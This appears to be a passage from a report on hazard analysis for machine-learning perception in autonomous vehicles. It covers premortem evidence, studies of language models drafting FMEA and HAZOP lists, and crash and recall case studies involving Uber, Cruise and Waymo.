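The question that starts the session may matter too. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), the psychologist Gary Klein recommends that, before work begins, a project's leader announce that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone privately writes down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading out one reason each until all are recorded. Klein argues that projects often fail because people are reluctant to voice their doubts during planning. In one of his examples, a military team was developing software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had been silent said that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention.

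Klein supports the method with a well-known claim that this kind of imagining makes people 30 percent better able to "correctly identify reasons" for what will happen. The source is an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in the experiment who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so "correctly" has no basis in the study. Someone who would have listed ten ways for a detector to miss a pedestrian might list thirteen, but the extra three could be far-fetched or could reword the first ten.

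Two later experiments that Collins summarizes tested the premortem itself. Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an influenza outbreak. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing either pros and cons or only cons. Lower confidence may be healthy, but it is not much evidence that the students found the plan's real weaknesses.

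Gallop and Bischoff (2016) used a task closer to the one a safety team faces. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks of adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project, so the judges could check whether a team had thought of the rare, serious problems that the original planners had missed. The premortem teams found more of these problems, and more risks that the judges rated both creative and plausible.

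This is the best evidence for the premortem so far, but it comes from a single scenario and doesn't show which part of the method helped. If the teams followed Klein's steps, they wrote privately before they talked, and Diehl and Stroebe's results suggest that this alone would have lengthened their lists. To isolate the effect of the premortem's other steps, researchers would need a brainstorming group that also starts with private writing.

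EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and reported that the technique had greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks. But this was the practitioners' own assessment, not an experiment.

A premortem can also draw attention to causes people can't control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports studies with 2,345 participants, some of whom were asked to explain imagined failures of their own sports predictions, health goals and word puzzles. The exercise lowered their confidence, but they tended to blame outside factors such as luck or the weather, and they did no more than other participants to improve their results. A perception team may be right to name the weather, since low sun can hide a pedestrian, but that explanation is not enough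 if the team never asks why it has no pictures of people at sunset.

### A session for one pipeline step

A team could use these findings in a session of about two hours on one pipeline step. Suppose the delivery truck's developers choose labelling. They invite a machine-learning engineer, a safety engineer, two annotators, a test driver and someone from the data-collection crew. The details that follow are invented.

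**Private lists (15 minutes).** The facilitator tells everyone that a year has passed, the truck has hit a worker in a loading yard, and investigators have traced the accident to the labels. Each person silently writes down every way this could have happened. They spend the last five minutes adding what the company had done, or failed to do, to let each one happen, which is meant to counter the habit of blaming outside causes such as the weather.

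In the 40-minute pooling step, the facilitator collects the sheets unsigned and puts every item on the wall, without scoring any or deleting the silly ones. Klein's simpler method is to have people read out their own items, but Diehl and Stroebe describe an experiment by Collaros and Anderson (1969) in which group members offered fewer ideas if they believed that all the others had experience of such groups. An annotator sitting among engineers may well hold back too. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014) reports that people who select ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones, which is a reason to put off deleting anything.

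Then the team talks, mainly to combine items. The test driver wrote that workers in loading yards push wire cages taller than themselves, and one annotator wrote that the instructions were to skip anyone behind a fence. Neither thought their own item was important, but together the items suggest that annotators may have skipped nearly everyone who was pushing a cage.

The team spends 35 minutes applying a few guide words to the labels, and everyone writes for a minute or two before each discussion. "Late" makes the other annotator remember that the labelling tool moves a box from one picture to the next at a steady speed, so the box trails behind a child who breaks into a run. For "incapable", the team discusses pictures so dark that annotators guess.

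**The existing checklist (20 minutes).** The team waits until now to open the ML FMEA template or whatever list the company already has. It adds the rows nobody had thought of and marks the items on the wall that the template lacks.

The evidence for these choices varies a good deal:

| Choice | Support |
|---|---|
| Write privately before talking | Many experiments, mostly on topics that need no special knowledge |
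| Assume that the accident has happened | Experiments found more reasons and, in one case with engineers, better ones |
| Ask what the company did or failed to do | Judgement, in response to a side effect that Gandhi and colleagues found |
| Collect unsigned sheets | Judgement, with indirect support from Collaros and Anderson |
| Use guide words after pooling | Judgement |
| Open the checklist last | Judgement, with indirect support from the fault-tree experiment |
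| Invite annotators and test drivers | Judgement, based on who is likely to know about the failures |

The last choice may matter most, though no experiment here tests it. If neither annotator had come, the engineers would probably still have made a longer list by writing privately, but it would not have included the sliding boxes.

The session also takes more staff time than it seems to. Six people for two hours is 12 hours, and holding a session for each of the eleven steps in the original ML FMEA would take 132 hours, more than four times as many as the lung cancer team spent on its whole analysis. A small company might do better running the full session only for the two or three steps that depend most on people's habits, such as labelling and data collection, and having the engineers write private lists for the rest.

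## Language models in hazard analysis

Many small companies can't spare six people for two hours per pipeline step, but a language model can fill in a worksheet within minutes. Language models, such as ChatGPT, are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to reply to whatever a user types (the prompt). Since 2023, researchers have used them to list hazards and failure modes and to write whole FMEA tables.

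Supporters often conflate the claim that a language model lists more hazards with the claim that it lists hazards no expert would have thought of. There is fairly good evidence for the first claim, but the second is much harder to show.

### Early tests with ChatGPT

The first experiments used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which analysts diagram which parts of a system control which others, then ask how each command could cause harm if it is missing, too early, too late or stopped too soon. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) described water heaters of varying complexity to ChatGPT and asked 78 yes-or-no questions, such as whether switching the heater on too early could make the water hotter than 90 degrees. They rated every word of the answers themselves. About 64 percent of the answers contained something correct and useful,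 but only 35 percent of the words were rated correct and useful. The share of wrong words rose from 11 percent for the simplest heater to 36 percent for the most complex, which was still far simpler than a truck.

Diemert and Weber noticed that even ChatGPT's wrong explanations often led them to insights of their own, as a guide word might. They also told ChatGPT that the dangerous events they had named were the only ones. In trial runs without that sentence, its answers had included others, such as the water freezing. The sentence made the answers easier to rate but suppressed the kind that a team looking for unknown unknowns would want.

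*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which shares its lead author, Yi Qi, with HILLS, tested STPA with ChatGPT. The researchers chose automatic emergency braking and a system for managing electricity demand because experts had already published analyses of both. ChatGPT missed some of the experts' items when asked for a complete analysis all at once, but covered all of them and added more when the researchers went step by step. The results were best when experts reviewed each answer before asking the next question, so the additions can't be attributed to ChatGPT alone. The published analyses may also have been in its training data.

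A prompt that followed STPA's template raised the share of correct items by 9 percentage points compared with a plain question, but it produced 1.5 fewer correct items per command than a general-purpose prompt. A team looking for unforeseen failures may be better off with the general-purpose prompt, even if its list contains more errors.

### Recent models and driving hazards

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, evaluated nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, on driving hazards. They collected 3,000 cases that certified engineers had analysed in industry workshops, and tested the models on 1,000 of them. In every case the car produces drive force when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, visibility, speeds and traffic vary. Given three solved examples in the prompt, each model had to describe the hazard, say who was at risk, and rate the risk. Another language model scored the descriptions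 against the engineers' versions, and its scores on a sample of 180 outputs agreed closely with those of human engineers.

The models were nearly perfect at naming the people at risk, but their average scores for describing how the accident would unfold never exceeded 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues still call the descriptions plausible, which they may be, since a believable account can differ from the engineers'. The models often left out curves, slippery surfaces and poor visibility, the details that turn a general hazard into a triggering condition. In one printed example, the engineers describe a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model describes a straight road and gives no distance. The comparison is a little unfair because the printed scenario gives the distance but does not mention a slope.

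The risk ratings were worse. ISO 26262 assigns hazards to classes A to D, or to "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough. The models put 14.9 percent of the hazards that belonged in classes A to C into QM. When the prompt also asked them to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41 percent. A few hand-written rules classified hazards better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

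This test can't show whether a model finds anything new, because a valid hazard that the engineers hadn't considered would count as a mismatch. To measure novelty, researchers have to remove the hazards the engineers had already identified from the model's list and examine the rest.

### Seventy-nine new failure modes

Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, applied language models to the failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of a tool that outlines structures on a cancer patient's CT scan and then plans the radiation. Outlining is a perception task, similar to drawing a box around a pedestrian. Experts had already carried out two FMEAs of the tool, which listed 68 and 290 failure modes.

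A team of physicists, software developers and quality engineers used four models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each member chose a model and prompted it in their own way. One supplied the user manual, for example, while others asked specifically about neural-network or data-handling errors. The team then judged the results together:

| Result | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected as vague, implausible or irrelevant | 44 | 23% |
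| Duplicates | 67 | 35% |
| New compared with the earlier FMEAs | 79 | 42% |

The paper gives no separate count of the items that matched the earlier lists, so it can't show how many of the experts' failure modes the models would have missed.

Finding 79 more items after two thorough analyses is good evidence that language models lengthen hazard lists, but most of the new items were minor. The 79 items had an average risk priority number of 36, and only three exceeded 125, a threshold from an earlier study. Those three were a user skipping the quality check because the software seems to have done it (360), staff silently leaving responsibility to one another (256), and nobody being assigned to check the outlines (192).

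These items are less new than they look. The experts' 2019 analysis, *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, had already ranked the lack of a comprehensive review by the physician fourth, with a risk priority number of 300. The later FMEA listed physics checks that nobody performed. Nair and colleagues reply that the earlier team blamed too much trust in automation, whereas the new item comes from confusion about who is responsible. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ, but it subdivides a known failure and doesn't identify one that experts could not have imagined.

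The study also had no comparison group. In the London antibiotic study, a second human team added about two thirds to the first team's list without any software. Nair's team members had all worked with the tool for at least three years and kept refining their questions, so they might have found many of the 79 items in another meeting without it.

### Recall and inference

The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* describes work by Xu (2025), in which ChatGPT suggested failure modes for electric scooters and car seats that human analysts had missed. Failure modes that are new to those analysts may already be documented elsewhere, such as in public vehicle recall records, which cover many kinds of defects. Renu (2025), in *Extracting FMEA information from publicly available datasets using large language models*, asked a chatbot for FMEA data with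 and without giving it American recall records.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues similarly sorted risks by whether the analysts know them and whether general published knowledge includes them. They expected language models to help with risks that are well known in general but that a particular team overlooks. Analysts still have to identify risks that are too new or too specific to one product to appear in published knowledge. Some risks are both unknown to the analysts and absent from published knowledge.

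For the delivery truck, a language model could suggest the movers' mirror, since CV-HAZOP's published list has a very similar entry. It could also suggest that the detector relies on shadows, but somebody would have to test the detector to find out. It could warn that annotators sometimes skip half-hidden people, but somebody would have to tell it that this contractor's annotators do.

A model can also draw inferences from the facts it is given. If an engineer types in the facts about the truck's high camera and its training pictures, a current model may well conclude that steep views of children are missing. Knowing to put these two facts in the same prompt is harder. A team could avoid this problem by supplying all its documents, including mounting drawings, labelling instructions and counts of each class. This may be the most promising use of a model for finding problems that nobody has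 yet deduced, since few people will read all those documents before a meeting.

A company could test whether models go beyond recall by using failures that it discovered after the model's training ended and never published. It would give the model and a team of engineers the same older documents, then count how many of the later failures each predicted. Neither Nair and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues ran such a test, so it remains unproven that models find failures that no expert would find.

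### What a small team gains

Recall alone could still help a great deal. A model would very probably have listed the omitted doses that the hospital teams missed. A start-up with four engineers lacks the experience of a large truck company, and a model can supply some of it. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* goes further by combining a language-model assistant with a database of failure modes from many FMEA studies. Surveyed professionals found the toolkit useful, though its developers want stronger safeguards against invented answers.

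*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that a model can help catch hazards that people miss. If people find 80 percent of hazards, a model finds 60 percent, and their misses are independent, using both cuts the missed share from 20 percent to 8 percent (0.2 × 0.4).

The result depends on that independence. If the model finds only 30 percent of the hazards that the people missed, 14 percent of all hazards remain unfound. If it finds none of them, all 20 percent remain, even though the model finds 60 percent of the total. The model probably helps most when the team has forgotten something ordinary, and least when nobody has written about the hazard.

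This arithmetic applies to a model that works alongside people rather than replacing them. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, tried a more structured method on a small manufacturing example. The model drew on retrieved documents, and people reviewed its description of the system before it proposed any hazards. The method produced better results than an ordinary language model and took less expert effort than a workshop, but its list of hazards was less complete than one made by experts alone.

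### False items and tired reviewers

Someone has to check every suggestion a language model makes. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) reports that only 19 to 37 percent of the generated scenarios were valid. At those rates, a reviewer would have to read about 270 to 530 scenarios to find 100 valid ones.

Language models are well suited to the tedious part of a guide-word analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they worked effectively through a checklist of ways a command can go wrong. A company could have a model go through all 390,286 pairs of CV-HAZOP combinations, but an engineer spending one minute on each answer would take about 6,500 hours to review them, or more than three years of full-time work.

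In Nair's study, language models and experts differed on how risky the items were. The models gave the 79 new items an average risk priority number of 110, compared with the experts' 36. Part of this gap arose because the team kept the higher number when duplicate items had different numbers. The order of the items is a bigger problem. The models and the experts agreed on which of two items was riskier about 53 percent of the time, when chance would give 50. A reviewer who reads only the model's top twenty could easily miss the items the experts consider most serious.

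*AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* reports a more optimistic result. A model drafted FMEAs from automotive diagrams, and its scores were 70 to 90 percent accurate against expert-validated answers, but it could not reliably come up with new ways to detect a failure.

Tired reviewers may also discard good suggestions, and they have the same blind spots that the model was supposed to cover. Nair's team rejected "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions" as not meaningful. The phrase is vague, but it describes the problem that premortems are meant to address, and such hesitation could easily let a bad outline through in a clinic where nobody is sure who checks outlines.

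*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), which deals with medical devices, recommends treating each output as a candidate and having experts inspect the source evidence before they accept it. This also makes outputs easier to reject, since experts can leave those without a source or a clear chain of reasoning until last. A simulator can do part of the checking for some driving hazards. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) counts a generated scenario as a triggering condition only if the simulated system violates a safety constraint in it.

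### When every team uses the same model

Two human teams tend to miss different hazards, but if every truck company uses the same model to list hazards, the lists may all have the same gaps. Switching to another developer's model might not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. On one set of questions, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

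*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent.

A safety team can pool the models' lists instead of taking a vote, and so keep an item that only one model suggested, which might be the most valuable one. These were multiple-choice questions, though, with 15 attempts at each, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky. Pooling lists of hazards would also pool the false items, so the extra coverage would require more reviewing.

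Giving the model different information may help more than using a different model. No competitor has this truck company's labelling instructions, its drivers' complaints or the sheets from its private brainstorming. The company should write those sheets before anyone uses the model, for the same reason it should open the ML FMEA template last.

An outside assessor who checks the company's analysis with the same model could repeat its omissions and mistake the agreement for confirmation. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied STPA to this kind of tool and found further hazards, including unlogged model calls and a tampered system description that steers the whole analysis. The company should therefore keep the prompts, the model version and the rejected items for the assessor to review.

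## Perception failures found on the road

Crash reports and recall filings describe failures that got past a company's own analysis and testing. Some are detailed enough for a reader to trace a failure to a design decision and work out who could have known about it and which question would have prompted them to mention it. The most detailed is about a 2018 crash that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona.

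### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, where there was no crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group and an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a second-by-second account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The road was dry and had street lighting, and the system reported no sensor failures.

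The system classified every object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that class and the object's tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already found it. Two rules mattered that night. The software stopped using an object's history whenever its class changed, and it gave no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as standing still.

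| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
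| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The woman was walking across the road, but until the last row the system treated her as either standing still or travelling along it. When her class stayed the same long enough for the software to build up a history of her positions, it predicted that she would follow the lane as a car or a cyclist would. When the class changed, the software lost that history. A program that ignored the classes and joined up her positions would probably have shown that she was crossing.

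At 1.5 seconds before impact the system planned to steer around the woman, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. The software then delayed emergency braking for one second, because Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay was meant to let the system check the hazard or the operator take over, but the operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. After the delay, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and its design did not allow full braking just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

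The braking limits in the report give a rough idea of how much the lost history mattered. The system could slow the car by at most 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. From 20 metres per second (45 mph), it therefore needed about 42 metres to stop. It had about 48 metres left at 2.5 seconds before impact, when it expected the "bicycle" to stay in the next lane, and about 22 metres at 1.2 seconds. A correct prediction at 2.5 seconds would have been just early enough to stop, and one at 3.9 seconds would have left plenty of room.

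The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors, so it did not treat the crash as purely a perception failure.

### Who could have known about jaywalking

According to the NTSB, "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Everyone who worked on the car knew, as everybody does, that people cross roads where there is no crosswalk. This is an especially clear example of what the background section calls unspoken knowledge.

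According to the NTSB, the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their speed that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The design could therefore handle some jaywalkers, but it was unlikely to classify a person pushing a bicycle consistently.

The second gap belongs under "not yet deduced". The engineers who worked on classification presumably knew that an object's class can flicker, and the engineers who worked on path prediction knew that a change of class cut off the object's history. Together these facts imply that the system may never correctly predict the path of an object whose class keeps changing. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of classes in the table, but someone could have found the gap by noticing that some objects flicker and asking how the system handles them.

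A team could have found the first gap while defining the problem ("Step Zero" in the 2026 version of the ML FMEA) by asking where people cross the road and whether the system accounts for them there. Asking the same question at the data-request step would lead to pictures of people in the middle of a block at night, pushing bicycles, prams and shopping trolleys.

The second gap is harder to find this way because the rule about tracking history is ordinary code that uses the model's output. A team could review every step that produces the model and never discuss that rule. A HAZOP of the data flowing from the classifier to the path prediction would be more promising. A team applying the guide word "no" to tracking history would have to say when an object has none, including every time its class changes.

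The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving unit lacked risk assessment mechanisms and people with a background in safety management, and Fortune (2019) reported that it had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. The crash shows what can happen without a proper analysis, so it can't be used to judge how well an FMEA or a HAZOP would have done.

Volvo had already equipped this car with an emergency braking system that could recognize pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse,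 but even a much weaker performance would have improved on the actual impact speed of 39 mph.

Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's class changes. Fortune reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the company's own assessment of a crash whose details its developers already knew, so it is weak evidence of how the new version would handle another unusual pedestrian.

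### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco stopped in the middle of a crosswalk because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, stopped, and then drove on about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

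Cruise commissioned a law firm and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into a single timeline. The taxi had been tracking the woman for about 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her. Within another second the taxi lost track of her, and after that it recognized her only intermittently. She entered its lane about 21 feet ahead, 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. Immediate braking would have avoided any contact, but the taxi sped up slightly. When it did brake, it was reacting to "occupied space", an obstacle it had not identified.

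After the impact, the software registered a contact with the side of the taxi. It relied on tracking data from just before the contact, when the taxi's own body hid much of the woman from the lidar. The taxi was programmed to pull over to a safer place after this kind of collision, and it set off a twentieth of a second after stopping. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. The taxi stopped again only because a slipping wheel put the system into a restricted mode. An error about the taxi's own position also contributed, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

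Exponent identified no hardware or software fault, which makes this the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers. Some staff at Cruise thought it impractical to track a pedestrian through such a collision, and called the case "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Their reaction is understandable. Most teams would not list a hit-and-run driver in the next lane throwing a pedestrian in front of the taxi, and a team that did might well give it an occurrence score of 1, the lowest score.

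But the dangerous situation is much simpler than the events that led to it. A person is under the car, and the car is about to move. People can get there in many ways. A cyclist can slip on a wet tram rail, or a child can crawl after a ball while the taxi waits for a passenger. Each is unlikely, but a company with hundreds of cars has to expect that one of them will happen eventually. A team that lists hazards by how they begin can dismiss them one at a time. Starting a premortem with "our car has dragged somebody" makes the team consider what the car does when a person is under it, however they got there.

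Most of the facts were probably available inside the company. The people who mounted the lidar knew where the car's body blocked its view, and the people who programmed the response to collisions knew that the taxi would sometimes pull over. Probably nobody had yet deduced the problem from these facts. Asking "What does the car do after a collision if it doesn't know where the person is?" connects them. It also suggests a remedy that doesn't require a better detector, which is for the car to stay where it is until a human has looked at the pictures. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed permission from the remote assistance team before moving again.

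At the data-request step, the matching question is whether the training data include pictures of people lying on the ground or partly under a vehicle. The company can't collect these pictures in traffic, but it can stage them with a dummy in a car park.

### An officer hidden by passing traffic

In November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled its cars because of a failure that resembles both of these. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the crash that led to the recall to 8 May 2026. A Waymo car came to a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong that draws on the recall filing, the car recognized an officer's signal to stop and stopped. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the junction looked empty, the car set off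 without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Waymo concluded that its software did not adequately retain an officer's signal while the officer was out of sight.

Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times). The recall covers all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

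In all three crashes, the system had useful information and then stopped using it. Uber's software dropped a pedestrian's history when its classification of her changed, Cruise's dropped a pedestrian after another car hit her, and Waymo's dropped an officer's instruction when a passing car blocked the view. Testing a detector on single pictures would not reveal this, because Waymo's software recognized the officer's signal correctly while it was visible. A team would have to ask about time, for instance by applying "early" to the deletion of stored information and asking what makes the system discard something it has seen, and whether that could happen while the information still matters.

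Every driver knows that a traffic officer's signal to stop holds until the officer changes it, and anyone who has waited at such a junction has seen traffic pass in front of the officer. The usual advice is to invite someone who has this kind of unspoken knowledge, but that might not have helped here. A traffic officer could have described a dozen odd situations and might never have mentioned this one, because no human driver needs to be told about it. The hospital teams that left out missed doses may have had the same problem. In such cases, the useful participant is someone who knows what the software stores and for how long.

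### A pole in an alley

Two years earlier, on 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car on its way to a passenger in Phoenix drove into a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley at 8 mph. Nobody was hurt. According to The Robot Report, the alley had poles on both sides, level with the road and with no kerb in front of them, and yellow lines marked the path for vehicles.

Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the US regulator that receives such filings. A collision could occur if four things were true at once:

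1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would avoid.

The filing doesn't define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. A low score makes sense for a plastic bag, since a car that swerves around every bag is dangerous too. For a utility pole it is plainly wrong, but the error had no effect unless the other three conditions were also met. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a post on a blog about autonomous vehicle safety, suggests that the car could probably drive down the middle of the alley without trouble. The post also raises the question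 of how such a score could get through peer review, simulation and road testing.

This is another problem that nobody had yet deduced, at least not the combination. The knowledge was spread over three groups. Mapmakers know about alleys without kerbs, perception engineers know how the score works, and the people who program manoeuvres know that a car pulling over leaves the middle of the road. An FMEA that considers one failure at a time would give each group a row with a harmless effect, because the other safeguards still work. It would be better to ask, for each row, what else would have to go wrong for the failure to hurt someone.

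One of the four conditions, the edge missing from the map, was also an ordinary process error. According to the filing, the new map meets Waymo's specifications near poles by including that edge, which implies that the old map did not meet them. A team reviewing each step of making the map could have asked, without having to imagine a crash, how anyone checks that every pole has an edge in front of it.

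It is harder to tell whether brainstorming could have uncovered the low score, because the filing lists the cause of the defect as "NR", for "not reported". If someone wrote a rule that gave low scores to thin objects, a colleague could have pointed out that poles are thin. If a model learned the low score from an accidental pattern in its training data, the team could have found it only by checking the scores of real poles.

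### Known failures that went on happening

A company may know about a problem before it issues a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers sixteen collisions between Waymo vehicles and chains, gates or similar barriers, none of which caused injuries. NHTSA had asked Waymo about seven of them, and Waymo reported the other nine. The earliest happened in December 2022, Waymo released the improved software in November 2024, and the recall followed in May 2025. Waymo states that its own safety processes had identified the problem, and that it was working on updates, before NHTSA began its investigation.

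Chains across driveways are common knowledge, and a team might have thought of one by applying the guide word "less" to an obstacle's thickness. But the chains were a known hazard (Area 2 of ISO 21448) for most of this period, so more brainstorming would not have prevented the later collisions. The filing attributes those collisions to how the system detected the objects or how it responded to them, but does not specify which applied to each crash.

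Waymo cars' entries into closed freeway lanes in 2026 show how much a team can still miss after it has found a failure. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to the cars either failing to recognize the construction zone or giving other freeway hazards too much priority over it. Waymo restricted freeway driving, improved the software and returned to the freeways on 25 June.

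Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more cars entered closed lanes. According to Tiền Phong, they did not correctly recognize closures marked by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. Waymo then limited where its cars could drive, but three days later three more entered a coned-off construction area. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways in the rest of the country. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that one of the incidents behind the ban involved a car that tried to get around a highway patrol vehicle during a "traffic break", which Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes as a rolling police roadblock.

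By June the company knew about the failure mode "does not recognize a closed lane", but it evidently did not know all the conditions that cause it. A worksheet row with that name would have looked complete after the June update, much like a row called "improper input". In this case a highway patrol officer has the expertise a team needs, and the team could ask the officer to list every way of closing a lane.

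Some recalls that look similar have little to do with perception. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off while its red lights were still flashing. Despite the resemblance to the case of the hidden officer, the filing refers to features intended to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars detected flooded lanes and slowed down but did not always stop, a problem that more training pictures of floods would not have solved.

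### How hindsight makes the questions look easy

All the questions suggested above come from someone who already knew the answers. Before the crash in Tempe, "What if an object has no tracking history?" would have been one item in a long list, alongside questions about clock errors, dirty lenses and birds. CV-HAZOP alone produces 884 combinations of parameter and guide word. With enough guide words, nearly any accident can be matched to one afterwards, so a match is weak evidence that the method would have prevented the accident.

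Uber's test vehicles had travelled the route of the crash about 50,000 times. In the eighteen months before it, they had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. One test car hit a bent bollard, one hit a parked car after the operator swerved, and passing pedestrians vandalized two. None had hit a pedestrian. A team that scored occurrence from these records would have ranked rear-end collisions first and people crossing in the middle of a block near the bottom.

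Still, hindsight makes some of these questions more unfair than others. A reasonable test is whether the team could have justified spending time on a question without knowing about the crash. "Where do people cross?" passes easily, because pedestrians are the people a car is most likely to kill and many of them cross away from crosswalks. Checking the map against its own specification also passes. A question that contains all four conditions of the pole collision fails, because there are countless other sets of four conditions. The question about a person whose position is unknown after a collision is somewhere in between.

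Researchers could test this by giving engineers the design documents written before a little-known crash and seeing whether they raise the relevant question and how high they rank it. The Tempe crash would be a poor choice because almost everyone in the field has heard of it.

### Failures that never reach a report

None of the main cases was clearly beyond the reach of expert brainstorming, but this doesn't show that failures beyond its reach are rare. Investigators look for causes they can explain, and a rule that deletes tracking history is easy to explain. It is much harder to explain why the lidar software in Tempe classified the same woman as a vehicle, then as unknown and then as a bicycle, or why the pole got a low score. Errors like these may come from learned quirks that brainstorming would miss.

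Published failures also don't show how many others analysis prevented. Suppose one company's cars have 100 serious hazards and its experts find 96 of them before launch. Another company's cars have 5, and its experts find 1. If every remaining hazard leads to a crash, both companies appear in the news four times. The first company's analysis found 96 percent of its hazards and the second's found 20 percent, but nobody could tell this from the crash reports.

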